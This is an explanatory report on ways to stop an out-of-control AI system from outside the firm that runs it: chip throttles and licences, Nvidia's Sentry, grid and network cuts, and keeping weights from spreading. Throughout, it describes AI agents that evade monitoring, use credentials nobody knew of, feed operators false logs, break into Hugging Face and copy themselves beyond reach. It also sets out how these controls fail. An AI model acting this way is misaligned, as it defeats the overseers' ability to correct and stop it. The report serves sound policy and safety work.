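At 1% of normal speed, an hour's work takes more than four days, which is close to a full stop. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a more adjustable method, which Ma and Forzani developed with two Princeton colleagues. Large models constantly move data between a chip's memory and its processing cores. The Princeton design slows that traffic by restricting either the chip's shared cache (a fast store for frequently used data) or the small memories beside the cores. Software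 would have no access to these controls, so a model running on the chip couldn't change them.

The researchers tested the idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre accelerator, using the kinds of calculation that three well-known open-weight models perform. A model first processes the user's prompt and then generates its reply piece by piece, and the two stages use memory differently. The table shows how much performance falls when each restriction is at its strongest, meaning one-eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

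| Restriction | Loss while reading the prompt | Loss while writing the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% |
| Slower responses from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to core memory | 63% | 17% |

No single restriction slows both stages severely, so an effective throttle would have to combine at least two. Each restriction adds at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is little extra circuitry. After a cut, performance settled within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani put the longest delay at about 50 milliseconds, but 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds at the clock speed they give. Either delay is short enough for an emergency.

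The throttle also slowed five of six ordinary programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, far less than it slowed the language models. The exception depends heavily on the memory beside the cores. Switching off some of the chip's cores instead slowed nearly everything. With the throttle, a hospital's imaging software might keep working on a chip that had become almost useless for a large language model.

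Cutting chip speed by 80% makes a task take up to five times as long. The agents' two days in July would have become ten if chip speed had been their only limit, but the real delay would have been shorter because agents also wait for other computers. Throttling is useful if somebody investigates during the extra time and the firm can't make up the loss by giving the system more chips.

The Princeton team has not built a chip, and it simulated only models answering users, not training runs. It also leaves open who would trigger the throttle. A trusted authority could send a signed message, but a firm or an AI system could try to block it. Petrie's expiring licences avoid that problem. A chip could use both methods, slowing by 80% when its licence lapsed and stopping only after several more days. A short breakdown at the authority would then slow customers without cutting them off, while a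 firm whose licence the authority refused to renew would lose most of its computing power within a day.

### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari's review rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI: seven that monitor computing, six that verify what firms claim about it, and seven that enforce rules. There are four grades. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built. These are the grades for enforcement:

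| Enforcement mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing or limiting service | currently deployable |
| Limits on connections between chips | speculative if built into chips; near-term if imposed on clusters from outside |
| Off-switches embedded in chips | requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Export controls on hardware | currently deployable |
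| Licensing and registration of computing | currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | currently deployable for monitoring and equipment restrictions; near-term for wider controls |

The grades are one researcher's reading of published work, not laboratory results, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They are still discouraging for anyone who wants an independent override soon. Of the mechanisms that can already be deployed, only the first can stop a system that is running now, and it depends on the cloud company. Export and factory controls determine who gets future chips. The mechanisms that an outsider could operate directly on a chip have no working prototype.

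The Princeton paper came out three months after these ratings. It gives engineers much more to work with on remote slowing, but it presents a simulation rather than a prototype, so the grade would probably stay the same.

According to Ansari, the 2024 CNAS report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the full mechanism, and that the mechanism would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, it would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

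### Who designs, makes and signs

An embedded switch would be physically independent of the firm running the AI system. That firm might carry the messages between its chips and the authority, but the security of Petrie's blocks doesn't depend on anything outside them. If the firm held back the messages, it would only stop its own chips.

The switch would depend on the chip industry, because a designer such as Nvidia would have to build it in and a manufacturer, usually TSMC, would have to make it. A weakness introduced at either company could be in every chip of a production run. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from hostile states, because attacking finished chips one by one doesn't scale.

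The key-issuer has the best chance of being independent. Petrie leaves open who it would be, but mentions national regulators or a group of countries bound by a treaty. A licence request contains a random number and nothing about what the chip is doing, so to stop one dangerous model, officials would have to find out which chips it was running on or refuse licences to a whole data centre. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks and keep a tamper-resistant record of what each chip had done. Officials could then refuse licences more selectively, but they would also learn a great deal about every firm's business.

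Proponents have three main answers to the dependence on chip firms: outside audits, published designs and shared keys. For audits, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. The sample need not be large. Suppose that somebody has altered 10,000 chips in a run of one million, or 1%. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

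The manufacturer must not choose the sample, and the examiners must be able to recognise an alteration. A weakness in the original design is harder to recognise because every chip then looks the same.

A published design makes that kind of weakness easier to find. Petrie and several colleagues have also proposed FlexHEG, in which one guard processor in a sealed enclosure supervises the whole chip. They recommend building the guard from open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Anyone could then search the plans for hidden weaknesses, and the physical audit would check that the finished chips matched the plans, though each check would be of little use without the other.

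To guard against theft or abuse of the signing key, Petrie would require several parties to use it together and would give different batches of chips different keys. Sharing the key reduces the risk of capture, as it does for any panel. But because the licence expires, the chips run only if the key-holders keep agreeing to renew it, so an absent holder counts as a refusal. If four of five must sign each renewal, any two can stop the chips by withholding their signatures. Raising the quorum therefore makes a wrongful stop easier instead of harder.

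FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring approval from either every government in a group or a majority of them. A majority is much safer, because if approval had to be unanimous, a single government could shut down the others' chips. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or decided what happens when one party fails to respond.

### Nvidia's objections and Nvidia's own products

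Nvidia publicly rejected hardware kill switches in August 2025, a few days after Chinese regulators questioned the company about possible tracking features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Its chief security officer, David Reber, called such mechanisms "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He argued that a single built-in control creates a permanent weakness and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, a US government plan of the 1990s for encryption hardware that gave officials built-in access, which failed after experts found flaws in it. He also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car.

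Nvidia had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake, but its argument could still be right. Reber's warning about single points of control applies less to Petrie's chip, which has thousands of blocks, than to the authority that issues the licences. An intruder who disabled the authority's computers for longer than a licence lasts would stop every chip that depended on them. Someone who destroyed all copies of the private key would disable those chips permanently, which is why Petrie wants backups in several countries or regions. Trust is also a problem, and engineering can't solve it. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a remote switch in foreign hands.

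Some of Reber's criticism concerns hidden mechanisms and doesn't apply to a switch that buyers know about and auditors can inspect. He said good security depends on layered safeguards, independent testing and the user's consent. An embedded switch could meet the first two conditions but not the third, because an override that needs the firm's consent isn't independent.

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced a product that newspapers called a kill switch. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes two layers. OpenShell is free software that confines each agent and controls which files, networks and tools it can use. Sentry monitors the agent from a separate processor, Nvidia's BlueField-4, and can cut it off within milliseconds when it crosses a boundary. This separation should keep Sentry working even if the agent escapes OpenShell.

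That makes Sentry independent of the agent but not of the firm. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("Nvidia monitors Nvidia") points out that Nvidia supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. The customer writes the rules that Sentry enforces, and Sentry is not part of the accelerator. A regulator could not use it to stop a laboratory's model without the laboratory's cooperation.

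Exame's *Nvidia cria plataforma para impedir 'fuga' de agentes de IA* (2026) reports that Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if the laboratories had been using it when they tested their models. This is plausible, because the agents crossed a network boundary that OpenAI had meant to enforce. But a firm could leave Sentry off, as OpenAI did with its own monitors during those tests. Nvidia also has an interest in the claim, since it sells the product and is the prospective owner of Hugging Face.

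Sentry doesn't contradict Reber's statement, because he objected to control by someone other than the customer, and the customer controls Sentry. But the product weakens any claim that it is impractical to supervise an AI system with hardware the system can't reach. If a public authority held a key to the same device, Sentry would be much closer to an independent override, and Nvidia would presumably object for the reasons Reber gave.

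### The Chip Security Act

US law is closer to requiring that chips report their location than to requiring an off-switch. Members of both parties introduced the location requirement, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that President Trump's administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it.

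The Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

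In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the sponsors, said Nvidia's own staff had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

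Nvidia's actions since then support Foster. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. It can't turn any of them off, because Nvidia wanted to avoid suspicion of a manufacturer's kill switch, as Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

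Location tracking is of limited use for an override. It could help officials list the places where a stop would have to take effect, but the Act covers only exported chips. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), and chips that never leave the country would be exempt.

When Foster was preparing the tracking bill in 2025, he also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* described this as significantly harder than locating them. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which would be close to the CNAS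 idea. Whether it created an independent override would depend on who issued the licences, whether the rule covered chips inside the United States, and whether licences had to be renewed.

### Chips without the switch

Nobody can add thousands of circuits to a finished chip, so every accelerator already installed would remain outside Petrie's scheme. Suppose that from some date every new chip carries the switch, that total computing power doubles each year, and that owners retire nothing. After three years the older chips would make up

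1 / 2³ = 12.5%

of the total. Growth has been faster than that. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips is doubling every 10 months. Three years contain 3.6 such periods, so the uncovered share would be

1 / 2³·⁶ ≈ 8.2%.

| Years after every new chip carries the switch | Uncovered if computing power doubles yearly | Uncovered if it doubles every 10 months |
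|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 3.6% |

The percentages fall only because the total grows. After three years, the uncovered 8.2% would still be all the computing power that existed on the starting date, minus whatever owners had retired. It could still run any model it could run on that date, and probably better ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing.

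The starting date matters even more, because each month of delay adds to the number of chips without a switch. CNAS estimates that developing the mechanism would take 18 months to 4 years. If the stock of chips keeps doubling every 10 months, it will be about 3.5 times its present size after 18 months and 28 times after 4 years. The growth estimate is for Nvidia alone and may not hold that long, but slower growth would also mean that chips with the switch took longer to outnumber those without it.

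The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer takes part. If chips without the switch continued to supply 20% of new computing power, the uncovered share after three years would be

8.2% + 0.20 × 91.8% ≈ 27%,

and it would never fall below 20%. Chinese manufacturers could easily account for such a gap. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict rules speed up a rival country's own chip industry, and a compulsory American off-switch might have the same effect.

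A licence for data-centre accelerators would also not cover smaller models that run on ordinary consumer hardware. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed open-weight models this way. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the frontier.

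If the big chip designers all adopted an embedded switch, it could eventually cover most of the hardware that the largest AI systems run on. Until some time in the 2030s, an outsider who needed to stop one of these systems would have to cut the power or network connection to the building that houses the chips.

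## Cutting power and network connections from outside

Cutting a building's power and network connections requires no new chips, so this kind of independent override could exist soonest. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an out-of-control system by cutting its electricity.

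### The ladder of responses

Colgan and colleagues place the power cut at the end of a six-rung ladder, because it is the costliest and least precise response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | developer, or the firm deploying the model | the system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily cut network access or revoke credentials | developer, cloud provider | the agent has accounts or credentials that no person knows about |
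| 3 | Shut down the model | developer | copies already run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the building | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | internet carriers, exchanges, operators of shared data centres | many companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
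| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computing abroad |

The developer, or a business working with it, carries out the first three actions. The building's operator may be a separate company or the developer itself. Only the forced network cut and the grid disconnection are designed to work without the firm's cooperation.

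Agents have already shown some ability to get past the earliest safeguards. Colgan and colleagues point to signs that agents can evade monitoring in tests, and to agents that obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

A government would need to cut the power only if every less drastic measure had failed. The developer might refuse to act or be unable to. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people might not agree in time that the system was out of control. A capable system could cause these four failures together by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, even if the failures looked unrelated. Treating them as independent and multiplying their small probabilities would understate the risk.

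### An agent in a rented data centre

The white paper illustrates the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, which several companies share. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

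Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also extracts payments described as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

The case is deliberately moderate, so officials would probably wait for their lawyers, though they might disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened a whole country. It also favours a power cut, because the agent runs in an identifiable place and, by assumption, can't quickly set itself up elsewhere.

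Even so, cutting the power could be difficult. Cutting power to the whole building would shut down the other tenants too. The agent also has access to utilities, possibly including the one that would have to disconnect it. If that utility opens its breakers through networked software, the agent might be able to interfere, so staff would need a way to open them by hand. Okamoto proposes this kind of separation.

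### What the law allows

Colgan and colleagues say the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. A judge might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

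The white paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail. These include difficulty finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. The paper criticizes current policy proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism fits the bills in Congress, which leave that to the firm.

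The legal conclusion is an interpretation by a team led by a political scientist, and a resourceful official might find a statute the team discounted, much as the Commerce Department used export rules for its June 2026 order. But that order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A utility that disconnected a large customer on doubtful authority could be sued, and would probably want a court order first.

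The federal government has recently used its emergency powers over electricity to maintain supply. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how President Trump directed the Department of Energy to use authority designed for wartime and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. It argues that this strengthened the president's role at the expense of the expert regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Extending the same authority to AI shutdowns would give the president control over those too, which carries a risk of capture.

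Finding the right building may become easier. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has drafted rules that would register the owners and operators of large computing sites. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the proposed threshold as 50 megawatts (MW) for sites connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The register would give an override holder a list of the biggest sites, but it would omit many smaller ones that could still serve a model, and it wouldn't show which models were running where.

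### Two accidental tests in Virginia

Data centres can switch themselves to backup power when their grid supply falters, as happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024. A protective device failed on a high-voltage line, and the line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to restore it, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the data centres' own equipment had moved them to backup power and that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

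The 2026 event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 on the morning of 22 July, part of a power line in northern Virginia pulled loose, apparently because of incorrectly tightened bolts. Demand on PJM's grid, which covers all or part of 13 states, fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute. The drop of roughly 3,800 MW was larger than the 3 gigawatts (GW) in some early accounts, and amounted to 22% of demand in the area served by the utility Dominion.

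| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre demand lost | about 1,500 MW | about 3,800 MW |
| Highest grid frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time for the grid to recover | about 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| When data centres returned to the grid | most of them after hours | within 30 minutes |

The recovery times measure slightly different things. The 2024 figure is for frequency, and the 2026 figure is for the wider balance between supply and demand. Wharton's and Dominion's findings on the 2026 event are also preliminary.

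The computing could continue because data centres have backup power. Batteries, or spinning flywheels at some sites, take over at once and last long enough for generators to start. NERC found that many data centres automatically switch to backup after several voltage dips in quick succession. They then stay on backup until someone reconnects them by hand, which is the main reason about 1,260 MW remained off the grid for hours in 2024.

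These events are good evidence that data centres can switch to backup power on a large scale. They are weaker evidence about how long a data centre could run on it, because grid power was available again and operators could switch back when they chose. The accounts also don't separate AI from other computing, and a site built only for training might have less backup than an ordinary data centre.

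In a smaller incident in July 2026, a data centre in Virginia that generates its own power lost its gas turbines and ran on diesel generators for 24 hours, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). An attacker working at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack could take about 3,500 actions in that time.

A day of backup power therefore delays a shutdown about as long as a 24-hour chip licence can. But the licence expires at a fixed time, whereas generators can run for as long as fuel arrives, so an order to cut the grid supply would also need to cover the generators and fuel deliveries. The operator could switch off the generators quickly, but an operator willing to do that could shut down the servers instead.

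### The danger to other electricity users

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. When a very large customer suddenly disconnects, power stations briefly produce too much, and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either change can damage equipment or cause further disturbances.

In July 2026, the first data centres to leave the grid removed 2,970 MW of demand, which raised the voltage. Within minutes, the high voltage caused others to leave, removing another 1,099 MW by Dominion's estimate. Disconnecting one dangerous site could drive its neighbours onto backup power in the same way. Power Magazine adds that power stations already running at minimum output cannot reduce it further.

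Shaver (2026), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says instruments could detect the fluctuations as far away as Illinois. He warns that disturbances of this size risk spreading and causing blackouts. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and its operators restored the balance well within the 30 minutes the standards allow. Both accounts can be true, because a grid can easily survive one event and still be in danger from a larger one. NERC notes that engineers have traditionally planned for the sudden loss of big power stations, not for losing this much demand at once.

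A deliberate disconnection should be safer than these accidents because the grid operator would know about it beforehand. It could also happen in steps. Suppose that a utility disconnects a 3,200 MW campus in eight blocks of 400 MW, ten minutes apart. The last block goes

7 × 10 = 70 minutes

after the first. Since backup power would keep the site running for hours anyway, the extra 70 minutes costs little. It would matter more at a site with no backup, where the holder would have to weigh the danger from the AI system against the danger to everyone else on the grid.

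A developer that serves its model from several campuses is harder to stop, because all of them would have to be cut off at about the same time. The grid operators would need to plan and practice the shutdown together. They would also need a plan for reconnecting the campuses, because NERC warns that reconnecting large loads too quickly can also disturb the grid.

### Powers to reduce a data centre's load

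Utilities and grid operators already have some power over how much electricity data centres use, though lawmakers and regulators created it for shortages.

Texas has gone furthest. According to Utility Dive, Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large customers to accept power cuts when the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect customers to protect the system. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* specifies that this applies to non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, so data centres already on the grid by then are exempt.

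Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains that, with some exceptions, utilities must have equipment to reduce a new large customer's load before connecting that customer. This is the most useful part of the law for an override because it puts a physical control outside the AI firm. Legislators who wanted an independent override could add a new reason for using the equipment without first having to get it installed.

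Under current law, however, a data centre can often keep working. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets the grid operator, once it has used up most other options, require a customer either to run its backup generators or to reduce its load. A firm with enough generators could run them and keep all its computing going. A separate programme for customers of at least 75 MW is voluntary and gives at least 24 hours' notice, which is reasonable for a heatwave but much too long for an attack by AI agents.

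Federal emergency orders treat backup power in a similar way. PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) concerns a January order from the Department of Energy on backup generation at data centres and other large sites. In May, PJM (2026) requested another order, effective the next day, so that it could direct data centres to switch from grid power to their own generators and avoid cutting off homes. These orders show that officials can move data centres off the grid at short notice, but their purpose is to free up electricity while the computing continues.

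Georgia offers the clearest numbers. OpenAI plans a campus near Savannah that will need about 3,200 MW, and under a 25-year agreement Georgia Power (2026) will be able to reduce the supply by up to 1,000 MW when the grid is under strain. The state's regulators have approved the contract, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. If the utility used the full reduction, the campus would still have

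3,200 − 1,000 = 2,200 MW,

or 69% of its normal supply. If computing fell in proportion to power, a task would take about 1.45 times as long. An attack that needed two days at full power would need just under three, compared with ten under the strongest chip throttle that the Princeton team simulated.

The reduction might not slow a dangerous system at all. OpenAI could presumably meet it by switching off other work and leaving that system at full speed. It could also replace the missing power with generators, unless the contract forbids that. Outsiders can't easily check, because the published contract is heavily redacted, as critics complain in NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*. The agreement also doesn't affect present systems, since the power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data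 center in Georgia* (2026).

Georgia Power's agreement was meant only to allow curtailment, but it shows that a developer will accept some outside control over its electricity in return for a connection. When the next developer asks to connect, a public authority could demand a larger reduction that also covers backup power.

### Data centres that generate their own power

A utility can't cut off a site that it doesn't supply. By July 2026 the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge was tracking 12 projects, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that planned to rely mainly on power generated on site. Developers choose on-site power mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but a side effect would be that a government couldn't shut down these sites by ordering a utility to disconnect them.

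Announced capacity often takes longer to build than planned, and some may never be built. In July New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus that Oracle is developing as part of the Stargate programme with OpenAI. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay.

The pipeline decision also shows that an off-grid site still depends on an outside supplier. A gas-fired campus needs a continuous supply of fuel, which the company delivering the gas could in principle cut off. Cutting off the gas would not disturb the public grid if the site had no connection to it, but the site's diesel generators would delay the shutdown. An override law would therefore have to cover gas suppliers as well as electricity companies, or it would become less effective as more campuses generated their own power. NERC's planned register would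 also miss off-grid sites, since its draft definition covers only sites with equipment connected to the main grid.

### Cutting the network instead

Backup generators can't restore a severed network connection. If the holder of an override could close every link between a data centre and the outside, an agent inside would lose contact with its targets almost at once. The machines and cooling would keep running, which would protect the hardware and preserve evidence for investigators without disrupting the power grid.

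Closing every link is the difficult part. A large data centre has connections through several companies, and Colgan and colleagues consider any missed path a problem. Suppose that a site has six connections and that the holder has a 95% chance of closing each one in time, independently of the others. The chance of closing all six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

The figures are invented, but they show why a plan needs agreements with the companies and an accurate list of connections before an emergency. The operator of a shared data centre would be a valuable partner because it can see which cables enter the building. If it also refused to cooperate, officials would have to go to each carrier separately, using legal powers that nobody has tested for this purpose.

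A network cut and a power cut could work together. Cutting the network would limit the damage in the first minutes, and cutting the power would end the computing later, once the generators had stopped. A network cut alone might be enough against an agent attacking other organisations. It would do less against a training run, which can continue without an outside connection, or against copies already running elsewhere.

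### Different reasons for failing

Even an unreliable power cut can add protection if it fails for different reasons than the other shutdown methods. A software shutdown fails if an agent takes over the accounts that control it. A chip licence fails if the chips are too old to have one, or if the people holding the keys cannot agree. A power cut's main weaknesses are backup power and slow courts, and neither makes a software shutdown less likely to work.

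Suppose that the developer's software stop fails 20% of the time and a power cut fails 50% of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%,

half the original risk. Now suppose that the developer adds a second software stop, which fails only 10% of the time but always in cases where the first has failed too, because the same stolen password defeats both. The combined risk is again 10%. A mediocre stop with its own weaknesses can be worth as much as a much better one that shares weaknesses with the existing system.

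The benefit shrinks if the same problem can make all the stops fail, as it does for a panel of key-holders. The false logs in Colgan and colleagues' scenario are one such problem, because nobody will use any of the stops without knowing of the danger. Another is an agent with access to both the developer and the utility. The argument for a separate energy control is therefore strongest when the breaker works by hand and the person in charge of it gets warnings from an independent source.

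### What remains if the system has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) assesses three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if a hostile AI system were already running across the world.

The most violent method is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The walls of many data centres would shield the equipment inside. The pulses would also damage the power and communications that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states could mistake the operation for an attack on them.

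A global internet shutdown might slow the rogue system's spread, but the internet has too many alternative routes for this to work fully, and it would severely disrupt essential services. The remaining option is to use specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for resources. This would be more precise than a shutdown, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of the specialised AI too.

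Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and planning. He considered only measures with global reach, so he left out cutting power to data centres, but he says such local measures are probably a critical part of an overall strategy. His findings therefore support preparing local cuts and using them early, while the system is still in a few known buildings.

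Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A breaker is useful only in the costly cases. For the impossible ones, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI system could attack.

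## Making sure a stopped system stays stopped

Critics of an independent override argue that a capable AI system would copy itself before anyone could shut it down. Whoever held the override would then cut power to one building while the system kept running in another. Whether the critics are right depends on where the system's weights are. The weights may be only on the developer's machines, also on hardware the developer doesn't control, or public and already held by many people.

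### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball distinguishes "rogue" agents, which do things that no human knew about or approved, from "truly sovereign" agents, which no longer depend on hardware their owner can switch off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and they did not try to copy the weights or find replacement machines. As a last resort, someone could have unplugged those computers.

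Ball takes the idea of sovereignty from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a self-sovereign agent as one that works without live supervision, earns and spends enough to keep itself running, moves or copies itself between providers, and adapts when conditions change. Of these, the ability to move or copy itself is the one that defeats an override. An agent that pays its own bills but runs on a single host still stops when the host turns off the machine.

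Ball considers sovereign agents inevitable, partly because people with money have told him they intend to release some. Qu and colleagues call them a near-term possibility but list obstacles. Agents' small errors build up over long jobs, and their attempts to improve themselves can break things that used to work. On a 2025 test of freelance work, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the jobs. Agents have improved a lot since, so that obstacle is probably smaller now. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes small agents already in operation that even the people who deployed them cannot control.

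### When only the developer has the weights

A stop can last if every copy of the system is on the developer's machines. The stored weights do nothing until someone loads them onto accelerators again. The main risk is that a firm losing revenue, or an agent with working credentials at another site, restarts the system. An override holder could guard against both by requiring the firm to encrypt the stored weights so that decrypting them takes the holder's key as well as the firm's. The weights would remain available to investigators as evidence, but the firm could not restart the system alone.

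The holder also has to keep the weights from leaving, and their size helps. A file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours, to leave over a connection of one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes more than nine days. A server that only writes text for users needs much less than 10 megabits, so a cap at that level would barely affect ordinary service. The agents in July had six unnoticed days inside OpenAI's network, in which a transfer at the capped speed would have moved about 650 of the 1,000 gigabytes. The cap would have to cover the whole site, because an agent could otherwise send pieces of the file through many servers at once.

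### How much hardware a copy needs

A copy outside the developer's control needs somewhere to run. To serve a model at a useful speed, an operator normally keeps all its weights in accelerator memory. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte,

plus some working space for the text it is processing.

One modern server can run a trillion-parameter model. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators. Eight Nvidia H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, provide 640 gigabytes, which is too little for a model that size. Eight of the later H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, provide 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough, and eight B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, provide about 2.3 terabytes.

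The largest models need more memory. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would not fit in one server of B300s. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit, probably with some loss of quality.

A single server is very hard to find. It draws roughly 10 kilowatts, while NERC's draft register would list only sites of 50 megawatts or more, about 5,000 times as much. The 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's tracking software already covers would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, and any of these could hold a copy of the stopped model if its chips had enough memory. Tracking shows where the chips are but not which model they are running.

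Finding most of the copies may not be enough. Suppose that a system has 20 copies and that investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

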